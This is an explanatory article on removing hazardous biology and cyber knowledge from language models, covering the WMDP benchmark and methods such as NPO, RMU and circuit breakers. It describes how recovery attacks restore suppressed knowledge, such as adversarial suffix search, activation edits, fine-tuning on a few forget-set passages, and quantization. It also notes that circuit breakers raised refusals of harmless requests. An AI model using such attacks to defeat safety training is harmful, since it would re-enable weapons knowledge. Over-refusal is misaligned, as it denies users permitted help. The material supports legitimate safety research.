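# Unlearning hazardous knowledge in language models and its robustness to recovery attacks

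## What it means to unlearn hazardous knowledge

Unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it loses a chosen part of what it learned and keeps the rest. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and unlearning edits those numbers. Interest in unlearning grew out of privacy law, since deleting a person's records from a database achieves little if a model trained on them can still reproduce them. More recently, researchers have applied it to knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer system.

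The cleanest way to make a model forget hazardous knowledge would be to delete the hazardous texts from its training data and retrain it from scratch. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls this infeasible for models with billions of weights. Unlearning methods start from the trained model and try to reach the same result with less computation. The survey's strict standard is that the resulting model must be equivalent to one that never saw the texts, and none of the families of methods it covers meets that standard.

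### Refusing and not knowing

Developers guard against misuse mainly by training a model to refuse. As a harmless example, suppose a developer wanted a model to stop telling users that Paris is the capital of France. Refusal training would teach the model to reply that it cannot help with questions about French cities, but the link between France and Paris would still be in its weights. Unlearning would remove that link, so the model could only guess. An ordinary user might find the two models equally unhelpful.

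An attacker who gets past a model's refusal can obtain the answer, but if unlearning has removed the knowledge, there should be no answer to obtain. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) illustrate this difference in *The WMDP Benchmark* with one biology question and one cybersecurity question that Yi-34B, a freely downloadable model, declined to answer. They ran an automated search for a string of characters that would make the model comply when added to the question. The search succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50 steps. A copy that had gone through unlearning was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours of computing. Two questions are too few to measure how well unlearning works, and gibberish under one kind of attack does not prove that the knowledge is gone.

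How much this matters depends on the attacker's access to the model. Someone who can only type into a chat window can try clever prompts, and the company can watch for them. Some companies also sell fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, through an API (the interface that connects customers' software to a model). The customer uploads example texts, and the company trains a copy of the model on them. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so an attacker can train it in any way, without a company filter. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) point out in *RepSelect* that such a release is irreversible, so nobody can patch a shallow edit afterwards. Refusal training protects open-weight models poorly because fine-tuning readily reverses it.

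Open-weight models are also not far behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January. The gap was 8 points on its capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The index measures general ability, and the lag in knowledge of pathogens may differ. Still, a safeguard that works only while the weights stay private seems unlikely to remain effective for long.

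Shankar and colleagues distinguish three degrees of unlearning. In behavioural suppression, the model stops producing the knowledge under ordinary prompting. In representation-level attenuation, the model's internal encoding of the knowledge has also weakened. True forgetting is the strict standard described above. They argue that suppression is enough against some threats, such as a chatbot reproducing copyrighted passages word for word, but that hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting because a determined attacker may have full access to the weights.

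### The forget set, the retain set and three goals

An unlearning method needs two sets of texts. The forget set contains the knowledge to be removed, and the retain set contains harmless texts on which the model's behaviour should not change. For the Paris example, the forget set might hold many rewordings of the fact ("Paris is the French seat of government"), and the retain set might hold sentences about Madrid, French rivers, or unrelated topics.

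Choosing a retain set is difficult. For biology, Li and colleagues built a forget set from the research papers their test questions were based on, and for cybersecurity they gathered passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They also prepared retain sets of general biology and general computing, but used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead, because training on retain texts too close to the forget set tended to restore the knowledge they had just removed. With WikiText, their method could not separate the hazardous part of a subject exactly from the rest, and it also removed some knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Sondej and colleagues instead matched every retain set as closely as they could to its forget set.

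Sondej and colleagues set out three goals that robust forgetting has to meet at once:

1. The targeted knowledge is gone. Researchers usually check this with questions that test the knowledge without repeating the forget set word for word.
2. The rest is intact. The damage that unlearning does to general performance goes by the name of disruption, and one common measure is how much worse the model becomes at predicting WikiText.
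3. An attacker cannot restore the knowledge. The usual test is a relearning attack, in which the evaluators fine-tune the unlearned model to bring the knowledge back and then measure its accuracy again. That second figure is the post-attack accuracy.

Each of these tests is easy to pass alone, but passing all three together is difficult. Overwriting all the weights with random numbers would remove every fact about France, along with everything else the model learned. Refusal training mostly preserves general ability and hides the fact from casual users, but it fails the third test. Reporting only the first two results for a method omits the one that matters most for a public release.

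Any unlearning method will also remove some useful knowledge, because much hazardous knowledge is dual-use. A security engineer needs to know how break-ins work, and a vaccine researcher needs virology. Li and colleagues suggest that a company could serve the unlearned model to the general public and keep the original for vetted professionals. This works only if the company controls access to the model, so it doesn't help with open-weight models.

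### The WMDP benchmark

Most experiments measure hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark that Li and colleagues published in 2024. Researchers from the Center for AI Safety (a non-profit research organisation), the University of California, Berkeley, and the data company Scale AI led the work with a consortium of academics and technical consultants. The benchmark's 3,668 questions cost more than $200,000 to develop and cover biology (1,273), cybersecurity (1,987) and chemistry (408). Li and colleagues ran their unlearning experiments only on biology and cybersecurity because they were unsure that removing chemistry knowledge would justify the loss in general ability.

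Each question has four options. A harmless example would ask for the capital of France and offer Lyon, Paris, Geneva and Brussels. The evaluation software compares the scores that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest as the answer. The model doesn't write a reply, so the test cannot record a refusal. Blind guessing gives 25%, which is the score an unlearning method aims for. On 1,273 questions, guessing would score within about 2.4 percentage points of 25% in 95% of cases, so a biology score of 31% means that the model can still do better than guessing. Scores well below 25% would also be suspicious, since a model has to recognise the right answer to avoid it reliably.

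The writers began from threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to take. In biology, they followed the path from an idea through design, construction and testing, and focused mostly on agents that spread from person to person. In cybersecurity, they followed the stages of an attack: gathering information about a target, finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, delivering that code, and keeping control afterwards. Roughly 1,240 of the 1,987 cyber questions cover the second stage, which Li and colleagues regard as often the hardest part of an attack. Once somebody has packaged the exploit code, people with much less skill can use it.

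The questions deliberately avoid testing the most dangerous knowledge directly, because a public list of sensitive questions with an answer key would itself be a hazard. The writers instead asked about knowledge that precedes the sensitive material, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. For instance, a cyberweapon needs several working parts, and a question can cover one part without describing the weapon. Experts removed any question they judged sensitive, two further specialists checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers reviewed the set for compliance with US export controls.

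The benchmark therefore relies on the assumption that a model that loses knowledge of public topics closely related to hazardous knowledge will lose the hazardous knowledge too. Li and colleagues tested this on a private set of more hazardous biology material and reported that unlearning aimed at the public topics also lowered performance on the private set. The result is reassuring, but outsiders cannot check it because the material is private.

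A low score on the test suggests that a model lacks knowledge an attacker would need, although after unlearning that knowledge may only be hidden. A high score does not necessarily mean the model is dangerous, because it may know the individual pieces without being able to put them together. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) similarly cautions that the chemistry part of the test does not show whether a model would help a user in conversation or could apply its knowledge throughout a task of several steps.

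Downloadable models now do well on the WMDP benchmark. In 2024 Li and colleagues measured 82.2% in biology for GPT-4, then a leading closed model, and 63.7% for Zephyr-7B, the small open model on which they tried most of their methods. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives biology scores of 78.1% to 86.4% for four open models. The testing set-ups may differ somewhat, but these models plainly have knowledge to remove.

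### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and explaining why removed knowledge comes back requires describing a few of their parts. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token, for example after "The capital of France is". For each token, the model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model used in many of these experiments, this vector has 4,096 numbers. The model is a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it.

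Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so the vector at "is" comes to reflect "capital" and "France". The multilayer perceptron (MLP) module then transforms each token's vector separately. In the usual account, the MLP modules store much of a model's factual knowledge, and some of them shift the vector at "is" towards "Paris" by adding to it. After the last layer, the model converts that vector into a probability for every possible next token.

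A layer encodes a piece of text as a vector called a representation, and the numbers in that vector are called activations. Two texts with similar content tend to have similar representations, which helps the model but makes it harder to delete one text without affecting the other.

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. The standard loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the true next token. If that token is "Paris", a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The gradient lists how quickly the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. Ordinary training moves each weight a small step against its gradient, which lowers the loss and makes "Paris" more likely. The crudest kind of unlearning takes the same step in the opposite direction to make "Paris" less likely.

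For the weights in an MLP module, the gradient has a simple structure on which much of the later work depends. Such a module contains matrices of weights. Each matrix takes in a vector of activations $\mathbf{a}_t$ at token $t$ and puts out another vector. Working backwards from the loss, the training software computes the output gradient $\mathbf{g}_t$, which says how the loss would change if that output changed. Sondej and colleagues write the update to the matrix, leaving aside its sign and the size of the step, as

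$$\Delta W = \sum_t \mathbf{g}_t \otimes \mathbf{a}_t$$

The symbol $\otimes$ stands for the outer product, a table in which every entry of the first vector multiplies every entry of the second. With $\mathbf{a} = (2, 1)$ and $\mathbf{g} = (0.5, -1)$, the table has the rows $(1, 0.5)$ and $(-2, -1)$. The activation is the matrix's input at that token, and the output gradient shows how changes in the matrix's output would affect the loss. A method can filter either vector, or both, before it updates the weights.

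### Principal components

To filter a vector one needs to know which directions in it to remove, and principal components are the usual way to find them. Imagine representations with only two numbers each, so that every text becomes a dot on a sheet of graph paper. Suppose that the dots form a long thin cloud, shaped like a cigar, centred on the origin and tilted at 45 degrees. The first principal component is the direction along the cigar's length, where the dots differ most from one another. The second lies at right angles to it, across the cigar's width. To collapse the first component, or project it out, is to slide every dot parallel to the length of the cigar until it reaches the line across the middle. A dot that lay 8 units along and half a unit across now lies 0 along and still half a unit across. In symbols, if $\mathbf{v}$ is a direction of length one, the vector $\mathbf{a}$ becomes

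$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - \langle \mathbf{a}, \mathbf{v} \rangle \, \mathbf{v}$$

where $\langle \mathbf{a}, \mathbf{v} \rangle$ is the distance of $\mathbf{a}$ along $\mathbf{v}$.

Vectors with thousands of numbers have thousands of principal components, ordered from the most variance to the least, and a method can remove the first few dozen or few hundred and keep the rest. The components depend on which texts the vectors come from. Suppose the texts are sentences about capital cities. The first component might track whether a sentence concerns Europe or Asia, while the difference between Paris and Madrid might appear only in a component with much less variance.

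## How the standard methods suppress knowledge

Some recent methods filter activations and gradients before each update. Researchers compare them mainly with four older methods that don't: Gradient Difference, Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) and circuit breakers. These older methods usually train the model to lower the sum of a forgetting loss and a retaining loss. Gradient Difference and NPO calculate the forgetting loss from the model's output probabilities, while RMU and circuit breakers calculate it from the model's intermediate representations.

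### Gradient Difference

Gradient Difference combines gradient ascent, the reversed training step that raises the loss on the forget set, with normal training on the retain set. With $w$ for the model's weights, $S_F$ for the forget set, $S_R$ for the retain set and $L$ for the average loss, training minimises

$$L_{\text{diff}} = -L(S_F, w) + L(S_R, w)$$

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) applied this to language models and credited it to *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning* by Liu, Liu and Stone (2022). That earlier paper studies image classifiers that learn one task after another, and its main proposal is a different method, which trains a separate temporary network for any task that a user may later want removed and deletes the network on request. Liu and colleagues warned against simply making a model worse at the removed task, because the poor performance can reveal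 that the model once learned it. This privacy concern matters less when the goal is to remove knowledge of pathogens.

Because the loss on a token has no upper limit, the formula's total can keep falling as training suppresses a fact the model has already lost, even if this damages a fact it should keep. Suppose the forget set contains the fact that Paris is the capital of France, the retain set contains the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and the model gives each answer a probability of 0.9. The two losses are about 0.1 each and cancel out. Lowering the probability of "Paris" to 0.01 while leaving "Madrid" alone brings the total to about −4.5. Lowering "Paris" to 0.0001 brings the total to about −6.9, even if "Madrid" falls to 0.1.

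To test the method, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on this material and then tried to remove what the models had learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are fictional, the models could not have learned about them anywhere else, so training a comparison model that had never seen the removed authors took little compute. Maini and colleagues used a statistical test to compare the unlearned model's answers with the comparison model's. They counted a p-value above 0.05 as good forgetting, since it meant the test had found no significant difference between the two models.

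Gradient Difference and the three other methods tested did badly. With two authors to remove, no method reached a p-value above 0.01 on Llama-2-7B. With more authors, general performance fell steeply, and some models were producing gibberish after two passes through the forget set. When Gradient Difference removed ten authors from Llama-2-7B, the model's answers about the other invented authors became much worse. Its answers about real authors worsened less, and its knowledge of general facts hardly changed.

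Gradient Difference still did better than gradient ascent alone, so the retain set helped, but it also made training erratic. General performance dropped sharply and then slowly recovered while the forgetting faded, which Maini and colleagues attributed to an unstable balance between the forget and retain terms.

### Negative Preference Optimization

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, examined gradient ascent to find the cause of this damage. When they used it to make a model forget two of the invented authors, forgetting was best after the sixth update, and then both forgetting and general performance collapsed. Stopping early would help, but they found no pattern in when to stop.

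Gradient ascent pushes harder on a fact that the model has lost than on one that it knows. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives each possible token a raw score. The gradient of the log-probability of "Paris" with respect to its own raw score is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability of "Paris". When the model knows the fact well and $p$ is 0.9, the gradient is 0.1. When $p$ has fallen to 0.01, the gradient is 0.99, about ten times as large, and it keeps growing toward 1 as $p$ approaches 0.

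NPO replaces the unlimited loss with one that cannot fall below zero. It adapts a method of training chatbots from pairs of replies, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. A forget set supplies only rejected replies, so Zhang and colleagues dropped the preferred half of the formula. What remains is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \rho^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad \rho = \frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}$$

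Here $p_{\text{new}}$ is the probability that the edited model gives to a forget-set text after its prompt, $p_{\text{old}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model, and $\rho$ is their ratio. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forget set, and the developer chooses $\beta$.

With $\beta = 1$, the loss starts at about 1.39, because the two models are identical and the ratio is 1. When the probability of "Paris" has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, the loss is about 0.02. Another hundredfold drop would lower it by less than 0.02, whereas the gradient ascent loss would fall by another 4.6.

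The floor prevents collapse through its effect on the gradient. NPO's gradient for each example is the gradient ascent one multiplied by

$$W = \frac{2\rho^{\beta}}{1 + \rho^{\beta}}$$

This weight is 1 at the start and, again with $\beta = 1$, about 0.02 when the probability has fallen a hundredfold, so an unlearned example contributes almost nothing to the updates. With a very small $\beta$, the weight stays near 1 for much longer, and NPO reduces to gradient ascent.

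Zhang and colleagues also proved that the model's distance from the original grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. NPO thus slows the drift without stopping it. The proof covers a simple classifier whose forget examples barely overlap, so it may not carry over to sentences about biology, which overlap a great deal.

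NPO was a clear advance in removing the invented authors. Zhang and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-chat, a version of the same model trained for conversation. With ten authors to remove, only the variants of NPO passed the 0.05 mark. With twenty, only NPO combined with a retain term passed it while keeping most of the model's general performance. After they adjusted the weight of the retain term, this combination even worked for removing 90% of the authors. The edited model answered questions about removed authors fluently but with the wrong facts.

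To the researchers' surprise, increasing the retain term's weight from 0 to 2 improved forgetting as well as general performance. Forgetting got worse only above 2. They guess that the retain term preserves the form of an answer and leaves the NPO term to change the particular facts.

The fading gradient also limits how much the model forgets. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) reports that gradient ascent removes the targeted data more strongly than NPO. The invented authors are also an easy case because the models had learned about them in a few passes of fine-tuning just before the test, while a model learns virology from many documents throughout its original training.

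### Representation Misdirection for Unlearning

Any change that makes "Paris" less likely lowers an output loss, wherever in the model that change occurs. RMU instead steers the activations at one chosen layer, a contrast that *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) also draws between RMU and NPO. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) gives the loss as

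$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t} \lVert M_\theta(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2\right] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t} \lVert M_\theta(t) - M_{\text{ref}}(t) \rVert^2\right]$$

$M_\theta(t)$ is the edited model's activation at token $t$, $M_{\text{ref}}(t)$ is the original model's, and $L_x$ is the number of tokens in the text. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ is a random unit vector that stays fixed throughout training. The target's magnitude is set by $c$, and $\alpha$ weights the retain term. According to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), the entries of $\mathbf{u}$ come from uniform draws between 0 and 1, so none is negative.

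In an example where activations have only two numbers, if $\mathbf{u}$ is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $c$ is 10, the target is $(6, 8)$. The original activation might be $(1, -2)$ at the end of "The capital of France is" and $(1, -1.5)$ at the end of "The capital of Spain is". If the sentence about France is in the forget set, its loss starts at 125, and training moves its activation towards $(6, 8)$. Training moves the activations of all other tokens in the forget set towards the same point, so the later layers receive much the same input whatever the text was about. If the sentence about Spain is in the retain set, its activation has to stay where it was, so two activations that began half a unit apart must end up more than ten units apart.

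The edited layers therefore have to behave like a switch. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* describes the trained model as highly sensitive to keywords, with representations that stay distorted for all later tokens once it detects a hazardous concept. This would explain why the Yi-34B model that Li and colleagues attacked, which was trained with an early version of the method, produced gibberish rather than wrong answers.

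In the first version of the WMDP paper, Li and colleagues used an early form of RMU called Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT). They ran the original model on two prompts, one telling it that it was a novice at some hazardous topic and one telling it that it was an expert, and subtracted the expert activation from the novice activation. CUT then pushed each forget-set activation from its original position along this difference, towards what they hoped was a novice's state of knowledge. They argued that a meaningful direction would be more precise than a generic one. RMU nevertheless uses a random direction, which suggests that moving the activations a long way matters more than where they end up.

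The first results are for CUT. Li and colleagues measured them on an early set of 4,157 questions, so the starting scores differ slightly from those on the final benchmark. They also report scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

| Model | Biology, before and after | Cybersecurity, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% → 29.3% | 42.9% → 24.9% | 58.5% → 57.0% |
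| Yi-34B | 76.3% → 30.9% | 45.8% → 29.2% | 72.9% → 69.0% |

Li and colleagues' method lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score further than the three competing methods they tried, the best of which brought it down only to 45.2%. This is a good result on a test that consists only of questions. However, to save memory, they updated only the layer where they measured the activations and the two layers before it. The later layers stopped receiving input they could use, but they kept their original weights, including any biology facts stored in their MLP modules.

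Later variants mostly change the target. Adaptive RMU, described in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, replaces the fixed $c$ with a multiple of the length of the original activation. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that RMU is not selective, and its own method moves activations mainly along the dimensions that matter most for the forget set. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) criticises earlier work for ignoring how the choice of target affects the model's other behaviour. It mentions a variant that uses a refusal direction as the target, intended to make the model more honest.

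### Circuit breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) worked on a different problem, which was how to stop chat models from producing harmful text in response to adversarial prompts, which people write to get past a model's refusals. Such prompts vary endlessly, but they reasoned that the representations behind a harmful reply do not depend on the prompt that led to it. Training that disrupted those representations should therefore also block attacks that nobody had thought of yet.

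Their forget set therefore contained harmful replies rather than facts. They often left out the user's request, because a model given the request would refuse and never enter the state they wanted to change. The retain set contained ordinary conversations, harmless questions that sound dangerous and, for one model, extra examples of proper refusals.

They describe the method as an extension of RMU, but it has no random target. It compares the edited model's activation $\mathbf{r}_{\text{cb}}$ with the original $\mathbf{r}_{\text{orig}}$ for the same text, both taken from the residual stream:

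$$\mathcal{L}_s = \text{ReLU}\left(\frac{\mathbf{r}_{\text{cb}} \cdot \mathbf{r}_{\text{orig}}}{\lVert \mathbf{r}_{\text{cb}} \rVert\, \lVert \mathbf{r}_{\text{orig}} \rVert}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \lVert \mathbf{r}_{\text{cb}} - \mathbf{r}_{\text{orig}} \rVert$$

The first loss applies to the harmful texts and the second to the retain set. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. If the original activation is $(3, 4)$, an edited activation of $(4, 3)$ has a similarity of 0.96, and $(4, -3)$ has a similarity of 0. ReLU turns negative numbers into 0, so training stops pushing the vectors apart once they are at right angles. Pushing them further would achieve little, because an opposite activation would carry the same information with its sign reversed.

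RMU moves the activations for all forget texts to one point, whereas circuit breakers let each activation take any direction at right angles to its old one. Circuit breakers also have no distance $c$ to tune. When Zou and colleagues tried RMU's loss in their own set-up, training failed to converge. The cosine loss used in circuit breakers was the most stable of those they compared, though it has a flaw that later work corrected.

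A schedule shifts the emphasis from breaking to preserving. At step $t$ of $T$, the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_r$$

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Zou and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10 and trained for 150 steps. The two loss weights were therefore about 9.97 and 0.03 at the first step, 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and 5 each at the end. They applied the cosine loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained small add-on matrices in layers 0 to 20, leaving the model's original weights frozen. The run took 20 minutes on one GPU.

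They then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests, without an attack and under nine kinds of attack. The average compliance rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, with less than a 1% loss on tests of general ability. But the Llama model refused 6.2% of harmless requests, up from 2.2%.

None of the nine attacks changed the model's weights, so these figures don't show what happens when an attacker can fine-tune it. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) is one of the later papers that used circuit breakers to erase facts. It applied the method to short sentences stating biological and cybersecurity facts and then ran a relearning attack. A poor score on that test is a reason not to rely on circuit breakers for open-weight models,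 but it has little bearing on how well they do the job Zou and colleagues built them for.

### Unfiltered updates and late repairs

These losses all change an MLP matrix through the same product, $\mathbf{g}_t \otimes \mathbf{a}_t$, of the output gradient and the activation. On the first update, the choice of loss affects only the output gradient, because the activation comes from running the text through the model. For example, the activation $\mathbf{a}_t$ for "The capital of France is" is the same under Gradient Difference and circuit breakers in any layer that both train. None of the four methods removes anything from either vector, so the update includes whatever the activation has in common with sentences about Madrid as well as whatever is specific to Paris.

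The retain term then has to protect Madrid, but it mostly acts after the damage. In RMU and circuit breakers, this term measures how far activations have moved from their original values, so it is zero at the first step and has no effect until the forgetting term has moved them. The schedule for circuit breakers delays its effect further. Gradient Difference, and NPO with a retain term, use the ordinary training loss on harmless text. The original training has already made that loss low, so the term has little to correct until unlearning raises it.

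Sondej and Yang think this is the wrong way round. In their experience, breaking a model is easy, but repairing it takes a prohibitive amount of time and compute because its original training tuned the weights so finely. Retain texts are also hard to choose. A retain set with nothing about Spain does not directly protect "Madrid", but Li and colleagues found that a retain set too close to the forget set can undo the forgetting.

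## How recovery is tested and what the tests found

RMU and NPO can both lower Zephyr-7B's biology score on WMDP to below 30%, close to guessing. Researchers test whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden by trying to recover it.

### What the attacker can reach

Recovery tests differ in how much access they give the attacker. Some allow only text input, such as a few worked examples or an adversarial prompt. Others also let the attacker read and change the model's activations while it runs, or change its weights. Shankar and colleagues report that most published evaluations of unlearning assume text-only access, which understates the threat to any model whose weights are public.

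*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* reports attacks at all three levels on the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, whose biology score had fallen from 64.4% to 29.9%. Adversarial text alone raised the score to 53.9%, and changing the activations without changing any weights raised it to 64.7%.

Fine-tuning on just five passages from the forget set raised the RMU model to 62.4% and an NPO model to 47.4%. The same attack raised a third copy of Zephyr-7B, which had only been trained to refuse questions about hazardous biology, from 27.9% to 57.3%. So RMU protected the knowledge no better than refusal training did, and NPO protected it somewhat better.

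Quantization also changes the weights by storing each one with fewer digits. People routinely quantize open models to run them on smaller machines, so they could bring unlearned knowledge back unintentionally. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes quantization among its robustness tests for this reason. Knowledge could plausibly return because unlearning moves many weights only slightly, and rounding then erases those changes.

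### Training on some facts and testing on others

If a model can answer the questions after fine-tuning on the forget set, it may have learned the facts again from that training, as any model would. Evaluators can count the training steps it needed, but nobody knows how few would show that the knowledge was hidden rather than missing.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, got around this by attacking with one set of facts and testing on another. One of their datasets lists events of the 20th century with their years. The test runs as follows:

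1. Unlearn every fact in the dataset.
2. Split the facts at random into five equal parts and fine-tune the unlearned model on four of them, called T.
3. Measure accuracy on the fifth part, called V, which the attack never used.

T might contain the fact that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, and V the fact that Pac-Man came out in 1980. Learning the first date doesn't help a model work out the second. If accuracy on V rises far above chance after training on T, the dates in V must still have been in the weights, and the training only undid whatever was blocking them.

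Deeb and Roger also state what complete removal would mean. Let $\theta$ be the weights before unlearning, $U(\theta)$ the weights after it, and $Y$ the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Removal is complete if

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If history had gone differently and the right answer were 1949, the unlearned weights should look no different, apart from the randomness of training. Nobody can compute this quantity for a real language model, so accuracy on V after the attack stands in for it.

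The argument fails if T gives away the answers in V. To check this, Deeb and Roger made up a list of people with random birth years, then took a model that had never seen the list and trained it on T. Its best score on V was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. For the hazardous topics, they cut WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions from 3,260 to 785 by removing questions that tested a skill and questions that resembled one another.

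They then unlearned Llama 3 8B with Gradient Difference, with RMU, and with a method that trains the model on wrong answers. For the main results they kept versions that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the retain questions. Unlearning used plain sentences, while the attack and the test used multiple-choice questions. They summarised the outcome as

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on V of the unlearned model after the attack}}{\text{accuracy on V of the original model after the same attack}}$$

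The original model gets the same fine-tuning, so any benefit from mere practice at multiple choice should largely cancel out.

For knowledge from the model's original training (the historical dates, the reduced WMDP set and MMLU), the recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method. This ratio slightly overstates recovery because guessing alone earns 25%. If the original model scored 65%, a model that had forgotten everything would still show a recovery rate of about 38%. A rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%, which is still a poor result for the unlearning methods because it is about four fifths of the way from guessing back to the original score.

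Stronger unlearning did not prevent recovery. When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain questions fell to 25%, accuracy on the date questions was still high after the attack.

The exception was knowledge that the model had learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught a model the invented birthdays and then unlearned them. Recovery rates were below 35% for Gradient Difference and for training on wrong answers, but still high for RMU. They suspect that fine-tuning makes only shallow changes, which are easier to undo permanently. This is one dataset, but it is a reason to distrust robustness results on TOFU's invented authors, which models learn in the same way. An earlier version of the paper had reported recovery for the birthdays too, but its list contained a few duplicate names. Once the names were unique, most of the recovery disappeared for Gradient Difference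 and for training on wrong answers.

Recovering V is stronger evidence about what a model still knows than failing to recover it, because if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on T might leave V hidden. Deeb and Roger tried to build a hard case of this kind. They taught birthdays to the first half of a model's layers and then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, so the first half still held the facts. Accuracy on those facts dropped to 35%, and the attack brought it back to 83%. The attack can evidently recover knowledge that has been hidden quite selectively, at least in an artificial set-up. The test provides little evidence about skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent facts.

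Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B. Their results for RMU were:

| Facts | Original accuracy | After unlearning | After the attack | Share of the loss regained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% |
| Biology | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 62% |
| Historical dates | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 88% |

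Recovery was nearly full for cybersecurity and for dates. It was only partial for biology, although a model that scores 49.8% clearly retains considerable knowledge. RMU had also sharply lowered the biology model's MMLU score, from 65.1% to 45.5%. Methods that project common directions out of the update caused a smaller drop in the same experiments.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports worse results for well-known unlearning methods. None of them could prevent a relearning attack when the attacker tried enough learning rates. The attack trained on 1,020 WMDP biology questions and tested on 255 others. The original model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had scored 51% on those 255, but the attack could continue until accuracy passed 60%. A model that passed 60% had outscored the original, so part of its gain must have come from new learning or practice with the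 format. Deeb and Roger's denominator guards against mistaking such gains for recovered knowledge.

### What the attacker trains on

In Deeb and Roger's test, the attacker has most of the facts that the developer wanted to remove, but a real attacker may have far fewer. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied what they call benign relearning, where the training text is harmless and doesn't contain the answers.

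A toy experiment with common first names illustrates the idea. Researchers trained a model to memorise long strings of names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", then unlearned the strings until the model never produced the pair. When they fine-tuned it on strings that stopped at "Anthony", the model began to write "Mark" again, although that name was not in the fine-tuning data. With seven repetitions of the pair in the original strings, the pair came back in 100% of trials after the longest attack, but with a single repetition it never came back.

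Other training text worked less well. Training on English women's names brought the pair back in 20% of trials, and training on Japanese text ending in "Anthony" or on gibberish did so in 9%. Related text therefore worked much better, but even meaningless text had a small effect.

For relearning on WMDP, Hu and colleagues used general material based on public articles and checked that it contained no answers to the test questions. GPT-4 then graded the model's free-form answers to 70 questions from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92 before unlearning, 1 after unlearning with NPO and 5.08 after relearning. With Gradient Difference, it averaged 1.09 after unlearning and 5.2 after relearning. These grades reflect how relevant the answers looked to GPT-4, so a model that has merely stopped producing gibberish will score higher. They are weaker evidence about particular facts than Deeb and Roger's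 accuracies.

Training on the forgotten material is generally a stronger attack than training on other material. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that three passes over samples from the forget set raised the biology score of Zephyr-7B unlearned with NPO from 26% to 51%, and that the score reached 63% with 60 samples. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that training on substitutes for the forgotten examples recovered far less than training on the examples themselves.

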